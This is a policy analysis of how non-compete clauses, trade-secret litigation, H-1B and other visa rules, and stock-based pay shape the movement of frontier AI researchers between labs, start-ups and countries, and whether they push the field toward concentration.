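Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, tested whether engineers in Silicon Valley changed employers more often than those elsewhere. They used monthly data from a US government household survey to compare college-educated men in the computer industry across cities. Those in Silicon Valley had a monthly rate of changing employers about 0.8 percentage points higher, some 40% above the sample average. Computer workers in other Californian cities changed employers about as often as those in Silicon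 Valley, which suggests that the cause is state law rather than something peculiar to the Valley. Yet Californians in other industries changed employers no more often than people elsewhere, so the law alone does not produce high mobility.

The study measured churn, not firm size, and its model suggests that mobility could even increase concentration. When several companies work on the same problem and one finds a better design, engineers can move quickly to that company, which would help innovation but also leave more of the talent in one place.

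Michigan came closer to an experiment in 1985, when a new competition law repealed several old statutes, including the state's ban on non-competes, apparently by accident. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) used patents to track when inventors changed employers, and compared Michigan with states that still did not enforce non-competes. Mobility fell by about 8% in Michigan relative to those states, and by more among inventors with narrow specialities or skills tied to their employer. Frontier researchers often have narrow specialities. The method misses inventors who never patented again, so it may miss some who left their field because of a non-compete.

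In *Regional disadvantage?* (2015), Marx, Singh and Fleming found that after 1985 Michigan inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce non-competes, especially if they had many collaborators and highly cited patents. A place that enforces non-competes may therefore keep its inventors with their employers for a while and then lose the best of them. In AI, this would tend to move researchers from London to California, where most of the other frontier labs are.

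Hawaii changed its law in the opposite direction, banning non-competes for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared these workers with others in payroll records and estimated that the ban raised mobility by 11% and the wages of new hires by 4%. The Michigan and Hawaii changes suggest that non-competes reduce mobility by about a tenth. Neither study shows which employers gained from the extra moves, and pay differences in Hawaii's small technology industry are far smaller than those in AI.

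### Studies of firms and new businesses

*Non-competes, business dynamism, and concentration* (Kang and Fleming, 2020) comes closest to measuring concentration itself. After Florida made non-competes easier to enforce in 1996, large firms opened more workplaces there and increased their share of employment, while small firms opened fewer and lost share. Business in the affected areas became more concentrated. The new law would appeal to large firms with many employees to retain and make it harder for small firms to recruit experienced staff. Some of the large firms' growth may have come at the expense of neighbouring states, so a national law might have a smaller effect.

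Jeffers's *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (2024) combined LinkedIn career histories with changes in several states' laws. When non-competes became easier to enforce, fewer people left their employers, particularly in jobs that depend on specialised knowledge, and fewer founded companies in the same fields. Existing companies in those fields also invested more in buildings and equipment. Both results favour established firms, and in AI the equivalent investment would be in computing power.

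*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) covers every change in state non-compete law from 1991 to 2014. After an average-sized increase in enforceability, inventors in the state produced 16% to 19% fewer patents, weighted by citations, over the next ten years. Listed companies spent slightly more on research but produced fewer valuable patents, probably because they learned less from one another. The study also found fewer new businesses, which suggests that enforcement protects large firms. Patents are a weak guide to frontier AI, however, because labs keep many of their methods secret.

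There is strong evidence that non-competes reduce mobility and more limited evidence that they increase concentration. Almost all of this evidence comes from ordinary industries, where the largest employer cannot offer a recruit ten times what a small competitor can.

### Who gains from a ban

A ban on non-competes can help create a new competitor, as California's did with Anthropic. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and started the company within months. A one-year non-compete would have kept them from starting it for much of 2021, and some might have stayed at OpenAI. Anthropic has since become one of the largest employers of frontier researchers, so the ban gave researchers one more leading lab to choose from.

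The same freedom allows a rich lab to recruit from everyone else. Thinking Machines, also in California, could not have used a non-compete to stop its founding members from returning to OpenAI. Suppose one rich lab has 500 researchers and ten start-ups have 50 each. With non-competes, 10 people a year leave the lab for the start-ups and 10 move the other way, so the lab keeps 50% of the field. After a ban, the number of moves quadruples to 80 a year. If 30 people leave the lab and 50 join it, the lab grows to 520 researchers, or 52% of the field. If 50 leave and 30 join, its share falls to 48%.

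A ban on non-competes could shift researchers toward start-ups or toward large labs, depending partly on which employers used the clauses before the ban. If DeepMind has long non-competes and London's start-ups have none, a ban mainly frees DeepMind's staff to leave. If the start-ups have them too, a ban also lets rivals hire away their staff with offers the start-ups cannot match.

A ban in Britain would therefore probably help new companies to form, but it would do little to keep their best researchers from leaving later. David Silver's departure from DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London suggests that current British law does not stop well-funded founders. A ban would most affect the colleagues whom founders want to hire in the company's first year.

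### Training and secrets

Employers defend non-competes on two main grounds. One is that they will not pay to train people who can immediately take their new skills to a competitor. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with a 14% increase in training. In Britain, the competition authority's research linked non-competes to slightly more formal on-the-job training but not to other kinds, and Gopal and colleagues found no such link in the United States.

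The results probably matter little for frontier labs. Their researchers learn mostly by running experiments that the lab needs anyway, and labs in California spend enormous sums on those experiments even though they can't use non-competes. Training might suffer more at a small company that spends a year teaching a new graduate and then loses her to a richer rival.

The argument about secrets is stronger, because a researcher bound by a confidentiality agreement still remembers which training methods failed. The evidence on whether losing this knowledge to competitors makes companies cut research is mixed. According to the Department for Business and Trade, the FTC estimated that its proposed ban would reduce research spending by between 0% and 8.1%. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei's results suggest that such a fall need not reduce innovation, because companies also gain from one another's knowledge.

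None of these studies measures the harm to the public when a researcher's secrets help a rival release a dangerous model sooner. A non-compete is a crude way to reduce that harm, though, because it restricts a safety researcher who knows how to detect deception in a model as well as a colleague who knows how to train a stronger one. Limits on how labs share dangerous methods would target the problem more precisely.

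If non-competes are banned, labs may also restrict what their own staff can see, as the department expects some employers to do. That would protect secrets but weaken internal review, because safety researchers might lose access to details they need. Labs can also use both kinds of protection at once, as DeepMind did when it tightened its publication rules while using long restraints on departing staff.

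### Notice periods and trade-secret suits

Garden leave is the easiest substitute for a non-compete in Britain. Ward-Brennan predicted in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory* (2026) that companies would use more of it. The Competition and Markets Authority regards paid notice as one of several more targeted alternatives. Workers are better off being paid while they wait, but a start-up that wants to hire them has to wait just as long. DeepMind reportedly already relies on garden leave for some senior staff, so a law that covered only non-competes could leave their position unchanged.

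The government may also limit long notice periods. Before Burnham's speech in Manchester, Lyon's *Burnham to clamp down on 'unfair' non-compete clauses* (2026) reported that the crackdown would include them, and Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) noted that founders had campaigned against them. In the speech, Burnham promised only to "bring forward options" on other restrictive practices. English judges can already refuse to enforce garden leave for longer than an employer needs to protect its business, but few employees will want to pay for a court case while they are receiving a salary.

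Companies in California depend more on trade-secret law. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a court can stop a former employee from using such information, but it cannot bar her from a new job merely because of what she knows. Her old employer needs evidence that she has taken trade secrets or is likely to misuse them.

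The evidence in trade-secret suits against departing employees often consists of downloaded files. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had copied about 14,000 files before leaving to found a start-up that Uber then bought. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential material before accepting a job at OpenAI. A federal judge in California temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A trade-secret suit backed by evidence of copying can thus have much the same effect as a short non-compete, even in a state that bans non-competes.

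A suit against the new employer is harder to win. xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had recruited several xAI employees to obtain the company's secrets. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint, with permission to amend it. The complaint described misconduct by the employees but not by OpenAI, and hiring people who know secrets was not enough to support the claim.

Apple's suit against OpenAI concerns the recruiter's own conduct. If Apple proves its claim about the use of codenames in job interviews, it will have the link to that conduct that xAI's first complaint lacked. The case could make labs more careful about what they ask in interviews without stopping them from hiring one another's staff. A large lab can afford such a dispute for years, but the threat of a suit may make a start-up withdraw an offer even when the candidate has taken nothing.

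## Visa rules

California's ban on non-competes gives limited help to a researcher who would have to leave the United States if she lost her job. Immigration law is federal, so it applies in California too, and a rival company cannot pay to remove the restrictions that tie her to her employer. These rules can affect concentration by influencing which American employer a foreign researcher works for and whether she works in the country at all.

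### How the H-1B ties a worker to an employer

To sponsor a worker for an H-1B visa, an employer must offer a job that requires specialised knowledge and normally a degree, promise the Department of Labor that it will pay at least the going rate, and file a petition with US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS). The visa lasts up to three years, and the employer can usually extend it to six.

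If Ines wants to move to a rival lab, the rival must file its own petition. She doesn't need her old employer's permission and can start work as soon as USCIS receives the petition, so the move is fairly easy. Leaving before the rival files is riskier, because an H-1B worker has at most 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, switch to another immigration status or leave the country. A frontier lab's lawyers can easily file a petition in that time. Colleagues who resign to found a company would have to set it up, raise money and file in the same 60 days, so they need to do much of the work before they resign.

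Congress allows 65,000 new H-1B visas a year, plus 20,000 for people with a master's degree or doctorate from an American university. The cap does not apply to universities, non-profits affiliated with them, or non-profit and government research organisations. An AI safety non-profit may be exempt if research is a fundamental part of its work, but a for-profit safety start-up is not.

The H-1B cap slows researchers' moves from universities to companies but not their moves between frontier labs. A worker normally counts towards the cap only once, so a researcher who has already been counted can change companies without being counted again. A researcher whose only H-1B job has been at a university has never been counted, and a company that wants to hire her must enter her in an annual lottery. Employers register candidates in March for jobs that start in October or later. If a start-up offers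 her a job in April, it may have to wait until the following March to register her, and she could not start until that October, 18 months after the offer.

Permanent residence, or a "green card", removes a worker's tie to the employer. In the usual employer-sponsored process, the employer first shows that it could not find a qualified American for the job, then petitions for the worker, who applies for residence when a place becomes available. Congress limits the number of places each year and normally caps the share for people born in any one country at 7%. Indian-born workers can wait more than a decade, while a Brazilian like Ines would usually wait much less.

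If a worker changes jobs early in this process, the new employer has to repeat the first two steps, though she normally keeps her place in the queue once USCIS has approved the first petition. The new employer must also prove that it can pay the offered salary, which is harder for a start-up with no revenue than for a large lab.

*How Restricted is the Job Mobility of Skilled Temporary Work Visa Holders?* (Hunt and Xie, 2019) used a national survey of American graduates to measure how much visa rules limit job changes. Workers on temporary visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans. But job changes rose sharply when workers received permanent residence, which suggests that applying for it had reduced their mobility by about 20%. The wait for a green card seems to restrict workers more than the H-1B does. The survey covered graduates in general, and AI researchers are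 probably more mobile when several labs are competing to sponsor them.

### The routes open to leading researchers

The most accomplished researchers can often avoid the H-1B. The O-1A visa is for people with "extraordinary ability" in science, business and some other fields. Applicants must have a major international award or at least three of eight kinds of evidence, such as original contributions of major significance, published research, high pay or a critical role at a distinguished organisation. Among green cards, the EB-1A has similar but stricter standards, and the EB-1B is for outstanding professors and researchers.

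| Route | Who files | Annual limit | What a change of employer requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B visa | Employer | 85,000, with exemptions | A new petition; work can start once USCIS receives it |
| O-1A visa | Employer or agent | None | A new petition, which USCIS must approve before work starts |
| EB-1A green card | The researcher or someone on her behalf | Yes | Nothing, once she is a resident |
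| EB-1B green card | Employer | Yes | Nothing, once she is a resident |

The O-1A has no lottery but still ties the researcher to a sponsor. The EB-1A offers much more freedom because she can apply for it herself, and changing employers doesn't cancel her application if she stays in the same field. Even in this category, people born in India and China have faced waits of several years.

Frontier labs can help their staff qualify for routes such as the EB-1A. A researcher's high salary and the lab's description of her part in a well-known model may make up for secret work she could not publish. Someone who has spent three years at OpenAI may therefore find it easier to get an EB-1A, and then to leave her employer, than an equally able researcher at an obscure start-up. The H-1B rules matter most for new graduates and engineers who do not yet have this kind of evidence.

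### The wage-weighted lottery

Employers want more H-1B visas than the cap allows, so USCIS chooses candidates by lottery. Through 2025, every candidate had the same chance. Starting with the March 2026 lottery, the Department of Homeland Security's rule *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) gives each candidate one to four entries, depending on which of four official wage levels the offered salary reaches for that occupation and area.

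If each entry had an independent 20% chance of success, a candidate with n entries would have a chance of

1 − (1 − 0.2)ⁿ.

A person with one entry would have a 20% chance of selection, and a person with four would have about a 59% chance, not 80%, because some people would win with more than one entry. The real lottery differs slightly because USCIS can select a candidate only once. Before the draw, DHS projected success rates for each wage level. *Analyzing Our H-1B Selection Results FY2027*, by the law firm Manifest Law, compares those projections with the results of the firm's own clients.

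| Wage level and number of entries | Chance if each entry had 20% | DHS projection | Manifest Law's clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 20% | 15.3% | 24.5% |
| 2 | 36% | 30.6% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 49% | 45.9% | 69.2% |
| 4 (highest) | 59% | 61.2% | 65.2% |

Manifest's clients did better at every wage level than DHS had projected. The data come from only one firm, which may be why level 4 did slightly worse than level 3. USCIS also enters people with advanced degrees from American universities in a separate pool for the 20,000 extra visas, which gives them up to eight entries in total, according to Foley & Lardner's *Annual H-1B Registration Window Opens in March 2026 With New Selection Process* (2026).

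Eligible registrations for the H-1B lottery fell by 38.5%, from 343,981 in 2025 to 211,600 in 2026, according to official figures in the Miami Herald's *H-1B Visa Applications Drop 38 Percent as USCIS Favors Master's Degrees* (2026). Of the people selected in 2026, 71.5% had advanced American degrees, up from 57% the year before, and 17.7% were at the lowest wage level. USCIS had not released detailed success rates by the end of July, according to the National Law Review's *Weighted Odds* (2026).

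Registrations had already dropped from a peak of about 759,000 in the lottery for the 2024 fiscal year, according to WSM Immigration's *USCIS Releases FY 2026 H-1B Registration Statistics*. More than half of those were for people whom several employers had registered. USCIS then began selecting people instead of registrations, which removed most of the advantage of multiple registrations. Much of the earlier drop was therefore in duplicates, but the 2026 drop seems to reflect lower demand. Immigration lawyers attributed it mainly to a new $100,000 fee on workers hired from abroad, who had made up about four in ten new H-1B employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers’ H-1B Lottery Wins Boosted Under New Trump Framework* (2026). Slower hiring in the technology industry also contributed.

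With fewer candidates, the odds of selection improved. USCIS selected about 120,000 of the 344,000 registrations in 2025, or 35%. If it selected as many in 2026, the average success rate was about 57%, consistent with the rates of well over 50% that several law firms reported to Bloomberg Law.

The weighting favours employers that pay high salaries, and AI start-ups often pay partly in stock, which generally does not count towards the wage level. In Santa Clara, in Silicon Valley, the highest level for one broad group of computer jobs starts at $223,142, according to Envoy Global's *2025-2026 Prevailing Wage Update*. A frontier lab that pays a young researcher $400,000 would get her four entries. A start-up that offers $150,000 and a large share of the company would get her fewer, even if its offer were worth more in total.

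Graduates of American universities in science and technology can usually work for up to three years on their student visas, so an employer may be able to enter them in three lotteries. At DHS's projected rates, a candidate at the lowest wage level would have a 39% chance of winning at least one, and a candidate at the highest level a 94% chance. A graduate who wants to stay in the country therefore has a reason unrelated to the work to choose the higher salary.

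### The $100,000 fee

President Trump imposed the fee by proclamation in September 2025. Employers had to pay it when they filed a new H-1B petition for a worker outside the United States. Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision* explains that it did not apply to extensions, or to graduates who switched from a student visa without leaving the country. Universities had to pay it, and Bloomberg Law reports that the fee stopped nearly all international H-1B recruitment by universities and hospitals.

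Courts have disagreed about whether the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas is legal. In December 2025 Judge Beryl Howell ruled that the fee fell within the president's powers under immigration law, according to Foley & Lardner. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had challenged the fee, appealed. On 8 June 2026, in a separate case brought by 20 states, Judge Leo Sorokin voided the fee as a tax that Congress had not authorised, CBS News reported in *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026).

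The government appealed and asked for a stay so it could keep collecting the fee during the appeal. The fee briefly took effect again while the appeals court in Boston considered the request, but the court denied the stay on 24 July, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Four days later, USCIS agreed to stop collecting the fee, according to AILA's *Federal Court Cases* (2026).

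The proclamation was due to expire on 21 September 2026, but Trump extended it for a year (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). On 30 September a second judge, Haywood Gilliam in Oakland, blocked the fee for a different reason: the agencies had put it into effect without following the required rulemaking procedures. According to *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked* (Ramesh, 2026), the government was not collecting the fee in early October. The law firm Fredrikson does not expect a final decision from the Boston appeals court until 2027.

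DHS proposed a permanent replacement in August. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the cap. DHS reached this figure by dividing $8.8 billion of government costs by 85,000 petitions. About a third of the money would go to immigration courts, so the fee has little to do with the cost of processing an H-1B petition.

| Hire | Fee under the 2025 proclamation (blocked) | Proposed $103,265 fee |
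|---|---|---|
| Company hires a researcher from abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Company hires a new graduate already in the US | No | Yes |
| Company hires a university researcher who has never counted towards the cap | No, if she is already in the US | Yes |
| University hires a researcher from abroad | Yes | No |
| Frontier lab hires an H-1B researcher from another company in the US | No | No |

The $100,000 fee works out to about $33,300 a year over a three-year visa. This adds about 3% to the cost of a researcher on a $1 million salary and 22% to the cost of one on $150,000. A frontier lab could easily afford the fee, but a start-up might have to choose between paying it and paying another engineer for several months. DHS proposes no discount for small employers. It estimates that the fee would have a significant economic impact on 11,051 of them, or 76% of the small organisations that filed petitions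 under the cap in the 2025 fiscal year.

The proposed fee would also reward employers for waiting. If a start-up paid $103,265 to hire a new graduate, a frontier lab could recruit her a year later without paying the fee, because she would already have counted towards the cap. The lab would then get much of the benefit of the start-up's spending. However, the proposal exempts universities, which removes one of the worst features of the original fee for anyone who wants researchers outside the big companies.

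### Which American employer gets the researcher

Visas appear to be one reason foreign graduates are less likely than Americans to join start-ups. Roach and Skrentny (2019), in *Why foreign STEM PhDs are unlikely to work for US technology startups*, followed doctoral students from American research universities into their first jobs. The foreign graduates were roughly half as likely as the Americans to work at a start-up, even though, as students, they had been at least as interested in doing so. Start-ups may be unfamiliar with visa sponsorship, and graduates whose right to stay depends on their employer have good reason to worry that a start-up will run out of money.

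Economists have used the H-1B lottery to study what happens to employers that fail to get a worker they wanted. Winners and losers differ mainly by luck, so the comparison is close to an experiment. In *Give Me Your Tired, Your Poor, Your High-Skilled Labor* (2022), Dimmock, Huang and Weisbenner found that start-ups that won a larger share of the visas they applied for were more likely to raise further funding and to be acquired or go public.

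Studies of firms in general disagree about the effects of H-1B visas. *The Effects of High-Skilled Immigration Policy on Firms* (Doran, Gelber and Isen, 2022) used lotteries for the 2006 and 2007 fiscal years and found that an extra H-1B worker largely replaced other workers at the firm and did not measurably increase its patents. *The Impact of Immigration on Firms and Workers* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) used the much larger lottery held in 2007 and found that firms that won more visas grew and were more likely to survive, without a net loss of jobs for American-born graduates. These effects were stronger in small, highly skilled and productive firms, which resemble AI start-ups more closely than the average H-1B employer does.

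A lottery is also riskier for a small employer than for a large one, even when every candidate has the same odds. If those odds are 50%, a lab that enters 20 researchers can expect to get about ten and has less than a 1% chance of getting fewer than five. A start-up that needs one particular person has a 50% chance of getting nobody.

None of these studies covers frontier labs. The results of Roach and Skrentny and of Mahajan and colleagues suggest that H-1B restrictions harm small employers more than large ones, but those of Doran, Gelber and Isen do not. The university exemption works against concentration, since it lets foreign researchers stay in the country without joining a company. Government testing bodies gain little from the exemption, because most US federal jobs are open only to citizens.

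### Which country gets the researcher

American AI research relies heavily on people from abroad. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) examined researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among top researchers working at American institutions, 38% earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. Undergraduate degrees don't reliably show nationality, and conference papers leave out much of the secret work at frontier labs. But according to the *New York Times*, the first 11 researchers Meta announced for its Superintelligence Labs in 2025 were all immigrants, and seven of them were born in China.

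Most Chinese researchers who came to the United States have stayed. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment study by Sheehan and Zhuang found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had been at American institutions in 2019 were still at one. The study cannot show how many younger researchers never came, and a lottery or an entry fee would affect that group most.

A company that cannot bring a worker to the United States may employ that person abroad instead. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, studied American multinationals after the H-1B cap fell sharply in 2004 and after later lotteries. Companies that relied more on the visa expanded more abroad, especially in Canada, India and China. She estimated that they hired about 0.4 extra workers abroad for every visa they failed to get, and that the most international companies hired about 0.9.

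A frontier lab that loses the H-1B lottery can hire the researcher at an office in London or Zurich instead. The United States loses a worker, but the lab's share of the world's researchers is unchanged. After a year, the lab may be able to bring her to the United States on an L-1 visa, which covers transfers within a company and has no annual cap. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) suggests the L-1 as an alternative to the H-1B. However, the L-1 ties her more tightly to her employer, because another company cannot take it over. A start-up with one office can neither hire her abroad nor transfer her later, so a rule that sends researchers abroad can still favour large companies.

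Other countries offer researchers visas that don't require an employer's sponsorship. Britain's Global Talent visa is for leaders and potential leaders in fields that include science and digital technology. Applicants normally need an endorsement from an approved body or a prestigious prize. Holders can stay for up to five years at a time, change jobs without a new sponsor, found a company, and apply to settle after three or five years. A foreign researcher at Google DeepMind in London might therefore need no new sponsor to leave but have to observe a non-compete, while a foreign colleague in California has no non-compete but needs a new sponsor.

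China introduced its K visa in October 2025 for young foreigners who work in science and technology or have studied them. Applicants do not need an invitation from a Chinese employer. The published rules mention research exchanges and business activities but do not make clear how far the visa allows ordinary employment. China has also long recruited Chinese scientists back from abroad, most of whom do not need a visa.

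### The case for the restrictions

Supporters of tighter rules argue that employers use the H-1B to hire foreigners for less than they would pay Americans. DHS cites a 2026 analysis by the economist George Borjas, who estimated that H-1B workers earned 16.1% less than American-born workers of similar age, education, occupation and location. By that estimate, an H-1B worker on $150,000 saves her employer about $29,000 a year, or $173,000 over six years. A fee of $103,265 would offset more than half of that saving. DHS says employers would then be less likely to choose a foreign worker over a qualified American unless they really needed the foreign worker's skills.

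This is a serious argument about the programme as a whole, but it fits frontier researchers poorly. Several labs compete for them, so a lab that paid a leading scientist 16% less than she was worth would probably lose her to a rival. A start-up that pays foreign and American researchers equally has no wage savings to cover the fee. Borjas's comparison also covers H-1B workers in general, most of whom do very different jobs.

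Borjas's simulations suggest that employers would still want at least 85,000 visas a year at a fee somewhat above $100,000. If so, the proposed fee would mainly move visas from employers that cannot afford it to employers that can, without reducing the number of H-1B workers.

The weighted lottery is easier to defend for this group. Under the old system, a researcher who could improve a frontier model had the same chance of selection as a junior programmer. Now her chance is much better. Connor O'Brien of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Newsweek that the government should go further and rank candidates by salary. A frontier lab could then almost certainly hire the foreign researchers it wanted, but a start-up offering $150,000 might never win a visa.

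Some people worry that foreign researchers will pass secrets to their own governments. The lottery and the fee do not address this risk, since neither involves a background check or limits what a researcher can see at work. Security checks and controls on access to sensitive research would be more relevant, and they could cover American staff as well.

The government could also limit how many foreign workers enter without making those it admits depend on one employer. For instance, it could keep the H-1B cap but give workers six months instead of 60 days to find a new sponsor, and let them keep their green-card applications when they change jobs. These changes would make it easier for a researcher to leave a frontier lab for a start-up.

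## Pay, stock vesting and the hiring of whole teams

A frontier researcher with a green card and no non-compete clause may still lose tens of millions of dollars by changing jobs, because most of her pay is stock that vests over several years. Her next employer can make up the loss if it is rich enough.

### What a pay package contains

The cash part of a package is a base salary and often a signing bonus. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic advertised base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade. Employers can usually reclaim some or all of a signing bonus from someone who leaves within about a year.

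Senior researchers receive more in stock than in cash. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at the price on the day of the grant. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee meets certain conditions. If a share was worth $3 on the day of the grant and later trades at $83, the option is worth $80 and the unit $83. If the price drops to $2, exercising the option gains the employee nothing, but the unit is worth $2.

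Both kinds of stock normally vest over four years. Under the usual first-year cliff, nothing vests for 12 months, then a quarter of the grant vests at once and the rest follows month by month. If Ines, the hypothetical researcher, received a grant of $40 million and the share price stayed the same, her stock would vest like this:

| Time since the grant | Vested | Unvested |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $40 million |
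| 12 months | $10 million | $30 million |
| 18 months | $15 million | $25 million |
| 36 months | $30 million | $10 million |
| 48 months | $40 million | $0 |

If Ines leaves after 18 months, she gives up $25 million, which a rival lab could replace with its own stock. To match that sum, a university that pays professors $250,000 a year would have to spend a hundred years of one professor's salary, and a charity with an annual budget of $5 million would have to spend its whole budget for five years. A government testing body could not pay it under civil-service pay scales, even if it had the money. Vesting therefore does more to keep her within the group of rich companies than to keep her at any one of them.

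The rival's replacement grant will normally vest over several years too, so she is just as expensive for a university to hire after the move. Waiting for her stock to vest may not lower the cost either. Suppose her lab gave her $10 million of stock every year, with each grant vesting evenly over four years. Once she had received four grants, $10 million of stock would vest each year, but she would always have between $15 million and $25 million unvested.

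A rising share price gives researchers more reason to stay. If the stock doubles after the grant, the $25 million becomes $50 million, and a rival has to match the higher figure. A start-up rarely has that much to offer, but it can give a founder a large stake that might one day be worth more. Such stakes help a few well-known scientists much more than the colleagues they want to bring with them.

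### Selling stock in a private company

Stock in a private company is hard to sell, even after it vests. Some companies arrange sales in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in such a sale, which valued the company at $500 billion. The company decides when to hold a sale and who may take part, so an employee thinking of leaving may wait for the next one.

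Options also make it harder to leave, because many start-ups give departing employees only 90 days to exercise the ones that have vested. Someone with options to buy 100,000 shares at $2.91 each, when the shares are worth $83, would have to pay $291,000 for them and would normally also owe tax on the $8 million gain. At a rate of 50%, roughly what the highest earners pay in California, the tax would be about $4 million, and she might have no way to sell shares to pay it. Some start-ups allow several years instead, which removes most of this pressure.

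### The offers of 2025

Pay rose most sharply in mid-2025, when Mark Zuckerberg personally recruited for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few candidates for senior posts had received offers of that size and that the sums covered more than a signing bonus. The *New York Times* later reported a package of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had turned down an offer of half as much.

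Two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, went back to OpenAI within about a month, *Wired* reported that August. A year later, Axios reported that several of Meta's prized recruits had soon left, some for OpenAI. A researcher who leaves a four-year package after a month forfeits nearly all of it, so the headline figures exaggerate what Meta paid. Meta was already worse than its main rivals at keeping recent hires, and the offers may have been a response to that.

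Buying out founders can cost far more than replacing an employee's stock grant. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a package worth up to $1.5 billion over six years if Meta's stock did extremely well. Meta disputed the description. Tulloch turned the offer down, then joined Meta in October 2025 on terms neither side has published.

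OpenAI responded partly by shortening its one-year vesting cliff to six months in April 2025 and abolishing it that December, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff that the change would let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before any stock vested. With no cliff, someone who left five months into a $40 million grant would keep about $4.2 million instead of nothing. OpenAI made joining less risky in order to recruit new staff, but this also gave them less financial reason to stay.

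The same newspaper calculated that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, roughly 34 times the average at other large technology companies in the year before they went public. Averages like this include salespeople and office staff as well as researchers, and a few very large grants can raise them.

### Stock before and after a listing

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and its listing price in November implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. A grant worth $4 million at the May price would have been worth up to about $6 million six months later. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that the prospect of such a gain was one reason colleagues had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google has been public since 2004, so its shares offer no comparable gain.

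Some researchers also feel they have little time left to earn this kind of money. According to Axios, they worry that AI systems will automate more of the work of building models and weaken their bargaining position. A researcher who expects her skills to lose their value in three years will prefer pay she can collect soon, which favours companies that have plenty of cash or are close to a stock market listing.

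Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised about $93.5 billion at $83 a share, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Anthropic (2026). Seven corporate investors, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second.

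OpenAI is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). In September, Altman ruled out a 2026 listing because the company had to work out what safety and alignment would require (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). The likely date is now 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). So for now, a researcher who wants stock in a leading lab before it lists has a reason to prefer OpenAI to Anthropic.

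Anthropic's prospectus shows that its employees held options on about 1.77 billion shares, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and about 1.03 billion restricted stock units. Together these were worth $232.5 billion at the listing price, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). The Anthropic figure is the current value of several years' grants, most of which the company made when its shares were far cheaper, so it is not comparable with the $1.5 million at OpenAI, which is the cost of one year's stock pay.

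The two kinds of award also differ in how strongly they encourage employees to stay. Holders of the restricted stock units had not yet worked long enough to receive the shares, and would lose them by leaving. At $83 a share, these units were worth about $85 billion, or $16 million per employee. The options were worth about $142 billion after subtracting the exercise price, but employees who leave can keep any that have vested.

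Nobody outside Anthropic knows how these awards are spread among its staff. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites a Hill.com estimate that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million each and about 600 early employees had more than $100 million. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the second group at 400 or more.

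Lock-up agreements limit how much stock staff can sell for a time after a listing. According to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with $20 million in vested stock could raise $2 million at once and $7 million a few months later, before tax and assuming a constant share price. The remaining shares will be released in stages through the next year, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A lock-up doesn't require anyone to stay in the job, so an employee can resign and sell her vested shares later.

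### What going public may do to a lab's staff

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* (Palazzolo) raised the possibility that many of the company's new millionaires would leave. It is too early to tell whether they will, so the best evidence comes from companies that went public decades ago.

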